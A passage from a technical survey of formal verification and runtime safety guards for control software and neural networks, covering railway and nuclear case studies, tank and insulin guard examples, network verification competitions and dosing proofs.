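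Both accounts could be true. RATP's team worked in parallel with the developers, so it may have found the anomalies before the final proofs, and some may have been faults in the specification that the code faithfully reproduced. Boulanger and Gallardo do not break down the number of anomalies. The line's safety record reflects both the proofs and a large independent test programme.

The proofs also relied on data about the track, such as the position of each block and set of points. The developers proved the code correct for any data that met certain conditions, so someone still had to check that the real data met them, as with the drug library in an infusion pump. RATP built a tool that converted the finished data back into its original form for comparison, and this alone revealed "a great many errors". Trains with drivers could also share the line, and a driver could override an order to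 stop, which no proof about the software covers.

The method has spread widely. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) reports that Siemens has adapted the Line 14 product for many other metros, including Line 4 in Paris, and that around 100 lines use an Alstom system whose code comes from B models. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that the European standard for railway software recommends formal methods at levels 3 and 4, and cites a European project that projected the financial benefits of formal methods at five times their cost.

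### The Darlington shutdown software

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario was the first in Canada to leave the decision to shut down a reactor to software. Its two independent shutdown systems stop the reactor in different ways and use different types of computer, so that one mistake is unlikely to disable both. The original programs were short, with 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 of Pascal by Kelly's count in *Parnas Tables*.

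By the late 1980s the software was finished and well tested, but the regulator did not know how to judge whether it was safe. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the computer scientist David Parnas's solution. One group wrote the required behaviour in mathematical tables. Another group read the code and made tables of what each part of the program did. Independent analysts then compared the tables and investigated every difference.

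The rows of such a table must cover every possible case, and no two rows may apply at once. In the later version of the software, for example, one table covers two buttons that request and cancel a special shutdown threshold. It has to include the case where an operator presses both at the same time, which the system treats as a request. It is easy to leave out a case like this in ordinary prose.

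The regulator granted a provisional licence in 1990. The station had been ready to start, so the delay was extremely expensive. The licence also prohibited any change to the software, because the regulator thought even a small change might require repeating the whole exercise. The operator, Ontario Hydro, had to redesign both systems.

For the redesign, engineers checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, instead of comparing the code directly with the requirements. They also proved results for ranges of constants, so that staff could later adjust a threshold within its range without a new proof. According to *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, engineers used the proof assistant PVS to verify most of the functional requirements. Wassyng and colleagues conclude that verification after development is much harder than it needs to be. Anyone who hopes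 to add proofs to an AI system already in use may face the same difficulty.

### Model checking in Finland

Since 2008, the Finnish research centre VTT has used model checking on the control logic of nuclear plants, working for both the regulator and the plants' owners. By 2020, VTT had found 66 confirmed design faults, according to *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021). A fault can belong to several of the groups below or to none.

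| What the fault involved | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment starting when it should not | 22 | 33% |
| Exact timing of events, to the millisecond | 20 | 30% |
| Wrong or badly timed action by an operator | 18 | 27% |
| Interaction between several systems | 8 | 12% |
| An output permanently stuck | 5 | 8% |

Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes a fault involving three redundant subsystems. Staff could switch one off for maintenance, and the logic was supposed to prevent them from switching off another at the same time. The model checker found a way around this. An operator switches off the first subsystem, then turns its switch back at the same moment as turning the second switch, and does the same with the second and third. The logic never registers more than one active switch, and all three subsystems end up disabled.

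Few testers would think to try this. The model had about 990 trillion reachable states, so a program that tested a million states per second would need 31 years to test them all. VTT's model checker uses a single formula to represent a large set of states, so it doesn't have to list them one by one. On another model, which had 66 trillion states, it checked each property in 5 to 15 seconds.

Many of the faults occur only after an unlikely series of events, and their possible effects range from a failed routine test to the loss of a safety function. Even so, the owner of the Loviisa plant changed the design of its reactor trip system because of the results. Unwanted starts are particularly hard to rule out by testing. They can also affect the grid, which would lose 1,600 megawatts at once if a false alarm shut down Olkiluoto 3, Finland's largest reactor.

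Pakonen reports that model checking has become standard practice in the Finnish nuclear industry. The commercial projects covered selected functions and assumed the hardware worked perfectly. In later research, VTT added single hardware failures to the models and found that this hardly slowed the analysis. Some counterexamples result from the analyst's mistakes in the model or the property, so a person has to review each one.

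### A demonstration for the US regulator

American plant operators have long complained that approval of digital protection systems takes too long and costs too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore paid the verification company Galois to build a demonstration trip system whose design would produce mathematical evidence from the start. *HARDENS*, Galois' summary of the project, describes how engineers first used solvers to check that the requirements were complete and consistent. They then wrote an executable model of the system. For critical components, they generated some code from the model and wrote other versions by hand, and they proved that all versions matched the model. They also verified the processor core against the official definition of its instructions.

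The demonstration never protected a reactor, and Galois had not finished moving the design to real hardware when it wrote the summary. Galois checked the complete chip with automatically generated tests rather than proof.

In *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems* (Birla, Carte and colleagues, 2024), NRC staff call the result a proof of concept and expect the approach to work partly because the logic of a trip system is simple. Another research team arranged the evidence into an assurance case and found gaps, mostly in the supporting evidence. Birla and colleagues also report that no hazard analysis method they tried could guarantee a complete list of hazards, and that plant engineers may find the proof tools difficult.

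Nuclear regulators around the world address the remaining uncertainty by requiring several layers of protection with different designs. American operators would like to need fewer layers, but proof alone is a weak reason to allow this. All versions of the Galois code match the same model, so a mistake in that model would appear in every version. Darlington's second shutdown system is much more likely to catch such a mistake because it has its own design and its own way of stopping the reactor.

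## Limits enforced while the system runs

Relays, reactor trips and brokers' order limits mostly compare a number with a fixed threshold. This check is enough for the infusion pump's cap of 5 ml per hour, because the pump responds to a new command almost immediately. A machine that responds slowly needs a guard that predicts future readings, because one that acts only when the reading reaches the limit will act too late.

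Such a guard repeatedly reads the sensors and the AI's proposed action, then uses a model of the environment to predict the worst outcome that could follow. If the system would still be in the safe set, meaning the states from which the guard can keep it within its limits, the guard allows the action. Otherwise it restricts the action or replaces it with one that engineers have already proved safe.

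### A tank with a slow valve

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank whose level must never exceed 10 m. With the valve open, the level can rise by 0.5 m a minute, and the valve takes 2 minutes to close. In the worst case, water enters at the full rate until the valve is completely shut, and the level rises another 2 × 0.5 = 1 m. The guard must therefore start closing the valve by the time the level reaches 9 m.

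The safe set depends on the valve as well as the level. A level of 9.5 m is within the limit and harmless if the valve is shut, but if the valve is fully open, the guard can no longer rule out an overflow. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but certainly will.

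Suppose limescale has built up and the valve really takes 4 minutes to close. The guard acts at 9 m, but water keeps entering for 4 minutes and the level reaches 11 m. The proof is still valid, because it established only that the tank cannot overflow if the valve closes within 2 minutes, and that assumption is now false. Timing the valve during the emergency would not help, since after 2 minutes the level is already at 10 m and rising. The operators would have to test the valve regularly, or set the guard to act at 8 m and give up part of the tank's capacity.

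Even with a good valve, the 9 m threshold is right only if the guard measures the level continuously. If it measures once a minute, the level could be just under 9 m at one reading and almost 9.5 m at the next. Closing the valve then would let the level reach almost 10.5 m, so the guard has to close the valve at any reading above 8.5 m. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines, warns that guarantees for continuous time do not automatically extend to a computer that samples readings at intervals or acts after a delay.

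### Simplex: switching to a backup

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system until a monitor detects that the system is about to leave the safe set. A switch then gives control to a simple, verified backup. For the tank, the backup is a single instruction to close the valve. The backup does not have to do the AI's job, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry between the two controllers fundamental to the design.

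Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, as with the 9 m threshold. For more complicated systems, the guard can instead simulate the backup at every step and switch to it while it would still succeed. The F-16 fighter has a guard of this kind to keep it from flying into the ground, although it overrides a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The guard rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving the pilot.

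The backup may be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the backup's plans at each step instead of verifying the backup in advance. The guard keeps the last backup plan that passed the check and follows it if a new plan fails. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup, but the checking program and its model of the system still have to be correct.

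Designers must also decide when to give control back to the AI. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control forever. A guard that instead lets the AI resume as soon as the level drops to 8.99 m may chatter, opening and closing the valve repeatedly until it wears out. A common remedy is to keep the AI out until the level has fallen well below the threshold, say to 7 m. Phan and colleagues also retrain the network after it proposes an unsafe action, and one of their test cases is an artificial pancreas.

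### Shielding: removing unsafe choices

A shield suits an AI that picks from a list of actions. The shield can remove unsafe actions from the list before the AI chooses, or it can check the AI's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off up to 1 litre per second, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

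A program builds the shield by treating the problem as a game in which one player sets the valve and the other chooses any flow within the stated ranges. The program finds every state from which the first player can avoid losing, whatever the second does, and the shield removes any action that could lead out of those states. The game has 602 states. The shield stops the AI from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because it could rise by 6 litres in the next three seconds and anything over 99 is too full in the model.

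Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield follows the rules and removes only actions that could lead to a violation under the stated flows. If the real inflow is 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer holds. The shield also has to stay in place after training. An AI trained with a shield may never have experienced the consequences of a bad choice, so it may keep proposing bad choices that the shield has to correct.

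### Control barrier functions: slowing down near the edge

The third method adjusts a continuous quantity, such as a flow or a motor's force, instead of choosing from a list. Engineers define a function *h* that measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The guard then allows only commands that satisfy this inequality:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

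The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

For the tank, let *h* = 10 − *L*, where *L* is the level in metres, and let α(*h*) = 0.5 × *h*. Suppose the valve can also stay partly open, and *u* is the rate at which the inflow raises the level, in metres per minute. If nobody draws water, the margin shrinks at exactly the rate *u*, and the inequality becomes:

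*u* ≤ 0.5 × (10 − *L*)

Below 9 m this permits the full 0.5 m a minute. At 9.5 m it permits 0.25, at 9.9 m only 0.05, and at 10 m nothing. The guard sends the valve the smaller of this limit and the AI's proposal, much like the pump's min(*r*, 5) but with a cap that falls as the tank fills. Above 9 m the remaining gap takes at least 1.4 minutes to halve, so it never reaches zero. In a machine with many motors, a solver finds the permitted command closest to the proposal:

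minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>AI</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general theorem. If a suitable *h* exists, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. The inequality also helps after a disturbance. If a wave pushes the water level above 10 m, *h* becomes negative and the inequality requires the level to fall, though this tank would need a drain for that.

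The choice of α matters because real valves can close only so fast. If α were 2 instead of 0.5, the guard would not intervene until the water reached 9.75 m. If the flow then fell steadily as the valve closed over 2 minutes, another 0.5 m of water would come in and the level would reach 10.25 m. With α at 0.5, the valve is just fast enough. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, advises engineers to match α to what the equipment can do.

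Engineers disagree about which method runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with Simplex and recommend barrier functions to prevent it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering and heavy computation among the faults of barrier functions and describes Simplex as better suited to small computers. Both can be right, because the mathematics of barrier functions assumes smooth correction, while a real computer corrects in steps.

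### GlucOS: a guard for insulin doses

GlucOS, the insulin system that uses a simple formula to limit a neural network's doses, has a guard and a proof, and has been tested on people. The network anticipates meals, while the formula, or "reactive safe model", uses only measured glucose and the insulin already delivered. Every five minutes, the guard adds up the difference between their doses over the past three hours and clamps the network's dose once the total reaches three hours' worth of background insulin.

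Venugopalan and colleagues base the limit on the idea that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same total insulin over a long enough period, because food determines how much a person needs. A good network only delivers some of it earlier. If the expected meal never comes, the body's background glucose production should use up the extra insulin within about three hours. This is an argument from physiology, and the researchers accept that a wrong prediction could still lead to low glucose.

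Besides the tenfold overdose, the simulations on 21 virtual patients covered a normal network and the safe model alone. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg per decilitre:

| What controls the pump | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Normal network, no guard | 88.44% |
| Normal network with guard | 86.84% |
| Safe model alone | 82.48% |
| Network ordering ten times the dose, with guard | 78.22% |
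| Network ordering ten times the dose, no guard | 0% |

With a well-behaved network, the guard reduces patients' time in the target glucose range by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The drop is largest for adolescents, from 85.23% to 82.38%. When the network is under attack, guarded patients do worse than they would with the safe model alone, but their average stays above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends.

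A second check sits between the pump and its driver, the 14,500 lines of code that turn commands into hardware signals. A faulty driver could deliver a dose of 3 units twice. The researchers tested the check with a pump attached to a stuffed animal. They altered the driver to add, drop and change commands, and the check caught every alteration.

Formal verification found nine bugs, all outside the core dosing algorithms. They were in parts that had seemed less critical, such as the user settings, but they affected dosing through subtle interactions. The team translated the corrected Dafny code back into Swift by hand because Dafny cannot generate Swift. If they made a mistake in that step, the proof would no longer hold for the app on the patient's phone.

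The proof also depends on how the patient's body responds to insulin, which changes from day to day. If glucose falls slightly faster than predicted, the monitor that compares prediction with measurement raises the glucose target by up to 10 mg per decilitre. In 90 days of one user's data, mismatches large enough to stop the insulin were present 9.0% of the time. The longest lasted 65 minutes, and the user has to take over only after two hours. In the one week the researchers reviewed with the user, exercise explained all five episodes of half an hour or more.

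Seven people took part in the deployment, but only one used GlucOS to deliver insulin. The other six used only its alerts, which warn of low glucose 15 minutes ahead. Their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months. The person who used GlucOS to deliver insulin spent 97.2% of the time in range during the first week of relying exclusively on the network, compared with 96.3% under the safe model. For 27.1% of the time, the pump followed the safe model's command instead of the network's. One person's week is too little data to show that the network helped or to estimate how often the guard would fail.

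### False alarms and overcautious guards

A guard can also do harm by intervening unnecessarily. Suppose the tank's gauge gives a false high reading once in 10,000 times. At one reading a minute, the guard will shut off the water for no reason about once a week. Waiting for two high readings in a row would remove nearly all of these false alarms, unless the gauge is stuck. But this adds a minute, so the guard would have to act at 8 m instead of 8.5 m.

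People switch off guards that annoy them. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn off the F-16's guard. Hobbs and colleagues report that its developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers decided from the results that the guard should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

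*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) analyses a guard that permits an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. If no action qualifies, the guard switches to a fallback. With poorer sensors, more states are possible, so fewer actions qualify, but the guard remains safe as long as the true state is one of those it considers. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three guards that rely on a fallback and finds that a poor fallback shrinks the safe set of each, just as a slower valve forces the tank's guard to act earlier.

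A badly designed guard can be worse than none. Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained AI controllers on one virtual diabetes patient and tested them on others (*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For seven of the eight training methods, the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. Adding a guard with fixed rules often made the results worse. The guard corrected high glucose so strongly that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

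A guard that forecast each patient's glucose up to two hours ahead did much better, adding as much as 14 points. However, Kwon and colleagues had to pause its forecasts when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg per decilitre, because small errors in that range made the guard recommend sugar repeatedly. The range includes the threshold for low glucose, 70, so the protection is missing where it may be needed most. The guard improves the average result in simulation, but it does not enforce a limit, because it makes risky doses less likely instead of forbidding them. An unannounced meal can also invalidate its forecasts.

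Tests of a guard should measure more than the accidents it prevents. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends also reporting the delay the guard adds, its false alarms and how often the system still completes its task. In simulations of power-grid operation, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) found that AI controllers without a guard performed badly under stress, while methods designed only for safety were too cautious. In Malik's combined design, the AI plans and a guard simulates each action before allowing it.

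### When doing nothing is unsafe

Closing the valve is a safe response only if nobody urgently needs the water. If the tank also cools a machine, it has a minimum level as well as a maximum, and the guard sometimes has to open the valve even when the AI's command is to keep it closed. The safe set then lies between the two limits. If the limits are so close together that the valve can't move fast enough to keep the level between them, no safe set exists, and the engineers need a faster valve or a bigger tank.

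Anaesthesia can depress the circulation if it is too deep and leave the patient aware during the operation if it is too light, according to *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*. A guard that stops the propofol in every uncertain case would therefore avoid an overdose but risk leaving the patient aware.

Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, show how easily a safety guard can prevent adequate treatment. They simulated nine high-risk patients and required that blood pressure never fall by more than half. When the guard used an exact model of each patient's response, all nine could be safely anaesthetised. In practice, nobody has such a model beforehand, so the researchers built a guard that had to be safe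 for all nine response patterns at once. It kept every patient's blood pressure within the limit, but most of the patients never became adequately anaesthetised.

To solve this, the guard used the patient's own readings to discard any response pattern whose predicted blood pressure differed from the measured one by more than 17%. The first few minutes of data ruled out the outliers, and all nine patients then reached the target depth with their blood pressure within the limit. The guarantee now assumes that the real patient matches one of the stored patterns. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, so an anaesthetist would still have to be ready to take over.

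On a power grid, supply and demand must match from second to second. If a large power station fails, the grid's frequency falls, and batteries have to feed in more power immediately. A guard that responded to uncertainty by disconnecting the batteries would make the shortage worse. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) instead uses a barrier function to adjust the output of inverters, the devices that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid.

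Their ideal guard keeps the frequency within its limits in the mathematical model, but it is impractical because it needs a central computer and a model of the whole grid. They therefore derive a version for each inverter that uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. This version has a weaker guarantee, since the frequency may pass its limit, but the proof provides an estimate of how far. The researchers test this version in a detailed simulation of a standard test grid. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) still describes such guards as a potential direction for research and notes that calculating the rate of change from a measured frequency can amplify measurement noise.

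## Proofs about a trained model

A guard limits an AI's actions without examining how the AI works. Neural network verification examines the trained model to prove that its output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated range. Claim B about the infusion AI was a small example. Such proofs matter most when a guard cannot simply correct the output. For example, a guard can cut an excessive dose to 5 ml per hour, but it has no obvious value to substitute for an unreasonable credit score.

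### Bounds and cases

A neural network is made of many small units. A common kind multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero. Consider a network with two such units and one input *x*, which ranges from 0 to 1:

*y* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.2. The simplest form of bound propagation finds the range of each unit separately. The value of 2*x* − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the left unit outputs at most 1. The value of 0.5 − *x* runs from 0.5 down to −0.5, so the right unit outputs at most 0.5. Together they output at most 1.5, a bound too high to prove the limit. This bound doesn't disprove the limit either, because the left unit peaks at *x* = 1 and the right unit at *x* = 0, and *x* cannot be both.

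Case splitting solves the problem by treating the range as two halves, divided at *x* = 0.5, where both units switch between zero and a positive output. From 0 to 0.5, the left unit outputs zero and *y* = 0.5 − *x*, which is at most 0.5. From 0.5 to 1, the right unit outputs zero and *y* = 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the limit of 1.2 holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the tool would have returned the counterexample *x* = 1.

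Better tools propagate bounds that are straight lines instead of single numbers. On this range the left unit never exceeds *x*, and the right unit never exceeds 0.5 − 0.5*x*. Their sum is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5*x*, which never exceeds 1, so this method proves the limit without splitting. But at *x* = 0.5 the bound is 0.75, while the network outputs 0. In a network with many layers, gaps like this feed into the next layer and grow. Modern verifiers compute lines first and split only where the bounds are too loose to show whether the limit holds, because a network with 300 units that can switch has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases in the worst case.

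### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks, each with 300 units, to replace its very large lookup tables. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and outputs scores for five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a sharp left turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

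In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, one of the first solvers that could prove exact statements about networks of this size. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to units that replace negative totals with zero. One rule they checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

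These networks became the field's standard test. It has ten rules, four that apply to all 45 networks and six that apply to one network each, which gives 186 pairs of rule and network to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recall that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 pairs with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the network follows the rule in 139 pairs and found counterexamples showing that it does not in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

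The competition's main track had 3,373 questions and 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 94% of the questions. It had also won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 92% and gave no wrong answers in the main track, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

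SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It looks for a counterexample, then propagates bounds through the whole range without splitting it. It proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu rules and decided 46% of all questions in the main track.

The winner's results varied greatly between networks. A parameter is a number that training sets, such as a weight.

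| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
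| Photos in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem. Those problems concern small changes to individual photos, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas the ACAS Xu rules cover wide ranges of positions and speeds. Another benchmark, on the stability of a flight controller, uses a network with only 275 parameters. The top two tools solved all 80 of its problems, but the third-best solved nine.

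The field is still moving quickly. In 2025, VGG-16, the vision transformers and the power-flow networks were in a secondary track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include. In 2026, all three were in the main track.

### What robustness means for a photo

Most verification questions about image classifiers concern local robustness, which means that the classifier gives a photo the same label after any change within a stated size. The tool proves this for one photo at a time. A typical limit lets each colour value change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the proof covers up to 5³⁰⁷² versions of the photo, far too many to test individually.

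Because the classifier's label may be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test photos that the classifier labels correctly and for which a tool has proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The first two rows of the table use CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, and the last uses TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories.

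| Photos | Permitted change per colour value | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, so making a model provably robust greatly reduces its accuracy. A hospital that chose the more robust model for its scans would gain protection against small alterations to the images but could miss more tumours in unaltered ones.

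Each proof also covers only one photo and small changes to it. The next photo from the camera needs a new proof, and a shadow or a slight turn of the camera can alter colour values by far more than 8. One benchmark models a moving camera in an indoor scene. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties and found six counterexamples, but the properties cover movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much less than a robot's camera moves between frames.

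### Networks that set power stations

Researchers can often prove statements about a controller's whole operating range. Grid operators decide how much each power station generates by solving AC optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest outputs that keep all generators, voltages and lines within their limits. The calculation is slow for large grids, so researchers train neural networks to imitate its answers. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues did this in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) for four test grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

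They compared two designs. The "power" network proposes an output and a voltage for each generator, and a conventional program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. This design is 40 to 140 times faster than the full optimisation. The "voltage" network proposes the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gives the line flows and generator outputs. This design is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the full optimisation.

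The voltage network can also be verified more fully, because a tool can propagate bounds through the algebra. For the power network, the proofs cover only the generators' active power and voltages, not the lines, because the tool cannot propagate bounds through the conventional program, which finds its answer by repeated approximation.

Ordinary training penalises a network for the limits it breaks on training examples. Giraud and colleagues added a penalty based on bound propagation. During training they repeatedly calculated how badly the network could break each limit for any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, and adjusted the weights to reduce that figure. They then used α,β-CROWN to search for the smallest upper bound on the violation that it could prove, trying a lower value after each proof and a higher one after a counterexample or timeout.

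The table gives these proved maximums for networks without and with the extra penalty. A voltage of 1 is the nominal voltage, and a generator output of 1 usually means 100 megawatts on test grids like these.

| Grid | Voltage network: generator output | Voltage network: bus voltage | Voltage network: line flow | Power network: generator output | Power network: generator voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
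| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 2.37 → 1.31 | 1.09 → 0.02 |
| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 6.06 → 1.14 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 29.73 → 16.50 | 2.33 → 0.10 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 38.86 → 4.11 | 2.83 → 0.09 |

Giraud and colleagues write that they verified "all operational constraints". This means that they proved a maximum for every possible violation, not that the networks obey every limit. Only two of those maximums are zero, for line flows on the 57-bus grid and for generator voltages on the 118-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, the proof allows a bus voltage to be outside its permitted band by up to 35% of nominal, when the whole band is usually 10 to 20% wide. The researchers accept that this may be too much for general use. They also write that the power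 networks' generator violations fell by at least 55%, but their own table shows a cut of about 45% on two of the four grids.

A guard can easily prevent some of the remaining violations by clamping a generator's output to its limits before sending the command. This doesn't work for line flows, which depend on the physics of the whole grid.

The largest "before" figures reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's behaviour. A violation of 3,820 would be about 382,000 megawatts, on a grid whose customers use 13,218. The tool had failed to find a tighter bound in the time allowed. On 5,000 sampled demand patterns, the worst violation was 0.75 without the extra penalty and 0.76 with it. The proved maximum fell by a factor of 800 while the tested behaviour hardly changed, so training with the penalty clearly made the network easier to analyse but did not clearly make it safer. Together,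 the test and the proof show that the retrained network's true worst case is between 0.76 and 4.66.

The penalty also lengthened training for the 793-bus voltage network from 20 hours to 28 and lowered its accuracy in matching demand at individual buses from 89.5% to 84.9%. The equations assume that every line is in service, so an operator who follows the N−1 rule would need further proofs for the grid with each line removed in turn.

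### A dosing network and any number of doses

A network verifier checks one output at a time, but a drug can build up over repeated doses. The antibiotic vancomycin, given every 12 hours, could reach a dangerous level in a patient who clears it slowly, even if each dose is safe on its own. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that the drug level stays within a limit after any number of doses. The network proposes a dose based on the patient's drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. A solver proves that the network follows a simple rule, and the proof assistant Rocq shows that the rule is enough to guarantee the limit.

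Their patient model treats the body as a single tank, as in claim C, but the drug enters gradually because the patient swallows it. A dose of *D* mg raises the level after *t* hours by:

*C*(*D*, *t*) = *D* × *k*ₐ ÷ (*V* × (*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ)) × (e<sup>−*k*ₑ*t*</sup> − e<sup>−*k*ₐ*t*</sup>)

Here *k*ₐ is the rate of absorption, *k*ₑ the rate of elimination and *V* the volume of the tank. Suppose *k*ₐ is 1 per hour, *k*ₑ is 0.1 per hour and *V* is 50 litres. The level then peaks after ln(*k*ₐ ÷ *k*ₑ) ÷ (*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ), or about 2.56 hours. For a dose of 1,000 mg, the peak is:

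1,000 ÷ (50 × 0.9) × (0.774 − 0.077) ≈ 15.5 mg per litre

Each milligram therefore adds at most about 0.01549 mg per litre. If the level is already 20 and the limit is 30, the next dose must stay below 10 ÷ 0.01549, or about 646 mg. In general, for a level *c* just before the dose:

*c* + 0.01549 × *D* ≤ 30

The exponentials have become a single constant, so the rule is linear in the network's input *c* and output *D*. The solver Marabou can check it for every level up to the limit and every permitted temperature, cell count, age and weight.

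The Rocq proof covers repeated doses by induction. If the level is within the limit just before one dose, it is still within the limit when the next is due. Doses are far enough apart for the previous one to have passed its peak, so the drug already in the blood can only decline, and the new dose adds at most the room left below the limit. The same argument then applies to the next dose. The rule is cautious because it adds the new dose's peak to the old level as if the old drug did not decline. In the example, 646 mg would actually take the level to about 26.4.

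### Checking the dosing proof

In this formula, *k*ₐ − *k*ₑ and the difference between the exponentials are both positive if absorption is faster than elimination, as here, and both negative if elimination is faster, so their product is positive in either case. The paper's prose reverses the two cases. The signs matter because the solver cannot handle exact exponentials and uses rounded ones, and the safe direction to round depends on the sign. The code in the paper's appendix has the correct signs and rounding, so the mistake affects only the explanation.

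A more serious gap is that, after the first dose, the theorem leaves out the drug that was already in the blood when treatment started. The starting level determines the first dose, but the total covers only the doses the network has given. For the patient who starts at 20 mg per litre and receives 646 mg, about 4.3 mg per litre remains from that dose after 12 hours and 6.0 from the drug that was there before, so the true level is 10.3. The theorem's total includes only the 4.3, and a network that acted on that figure could propose up to 1,658 mg, which would raise the true level to about 33.8, above the limit of 30.

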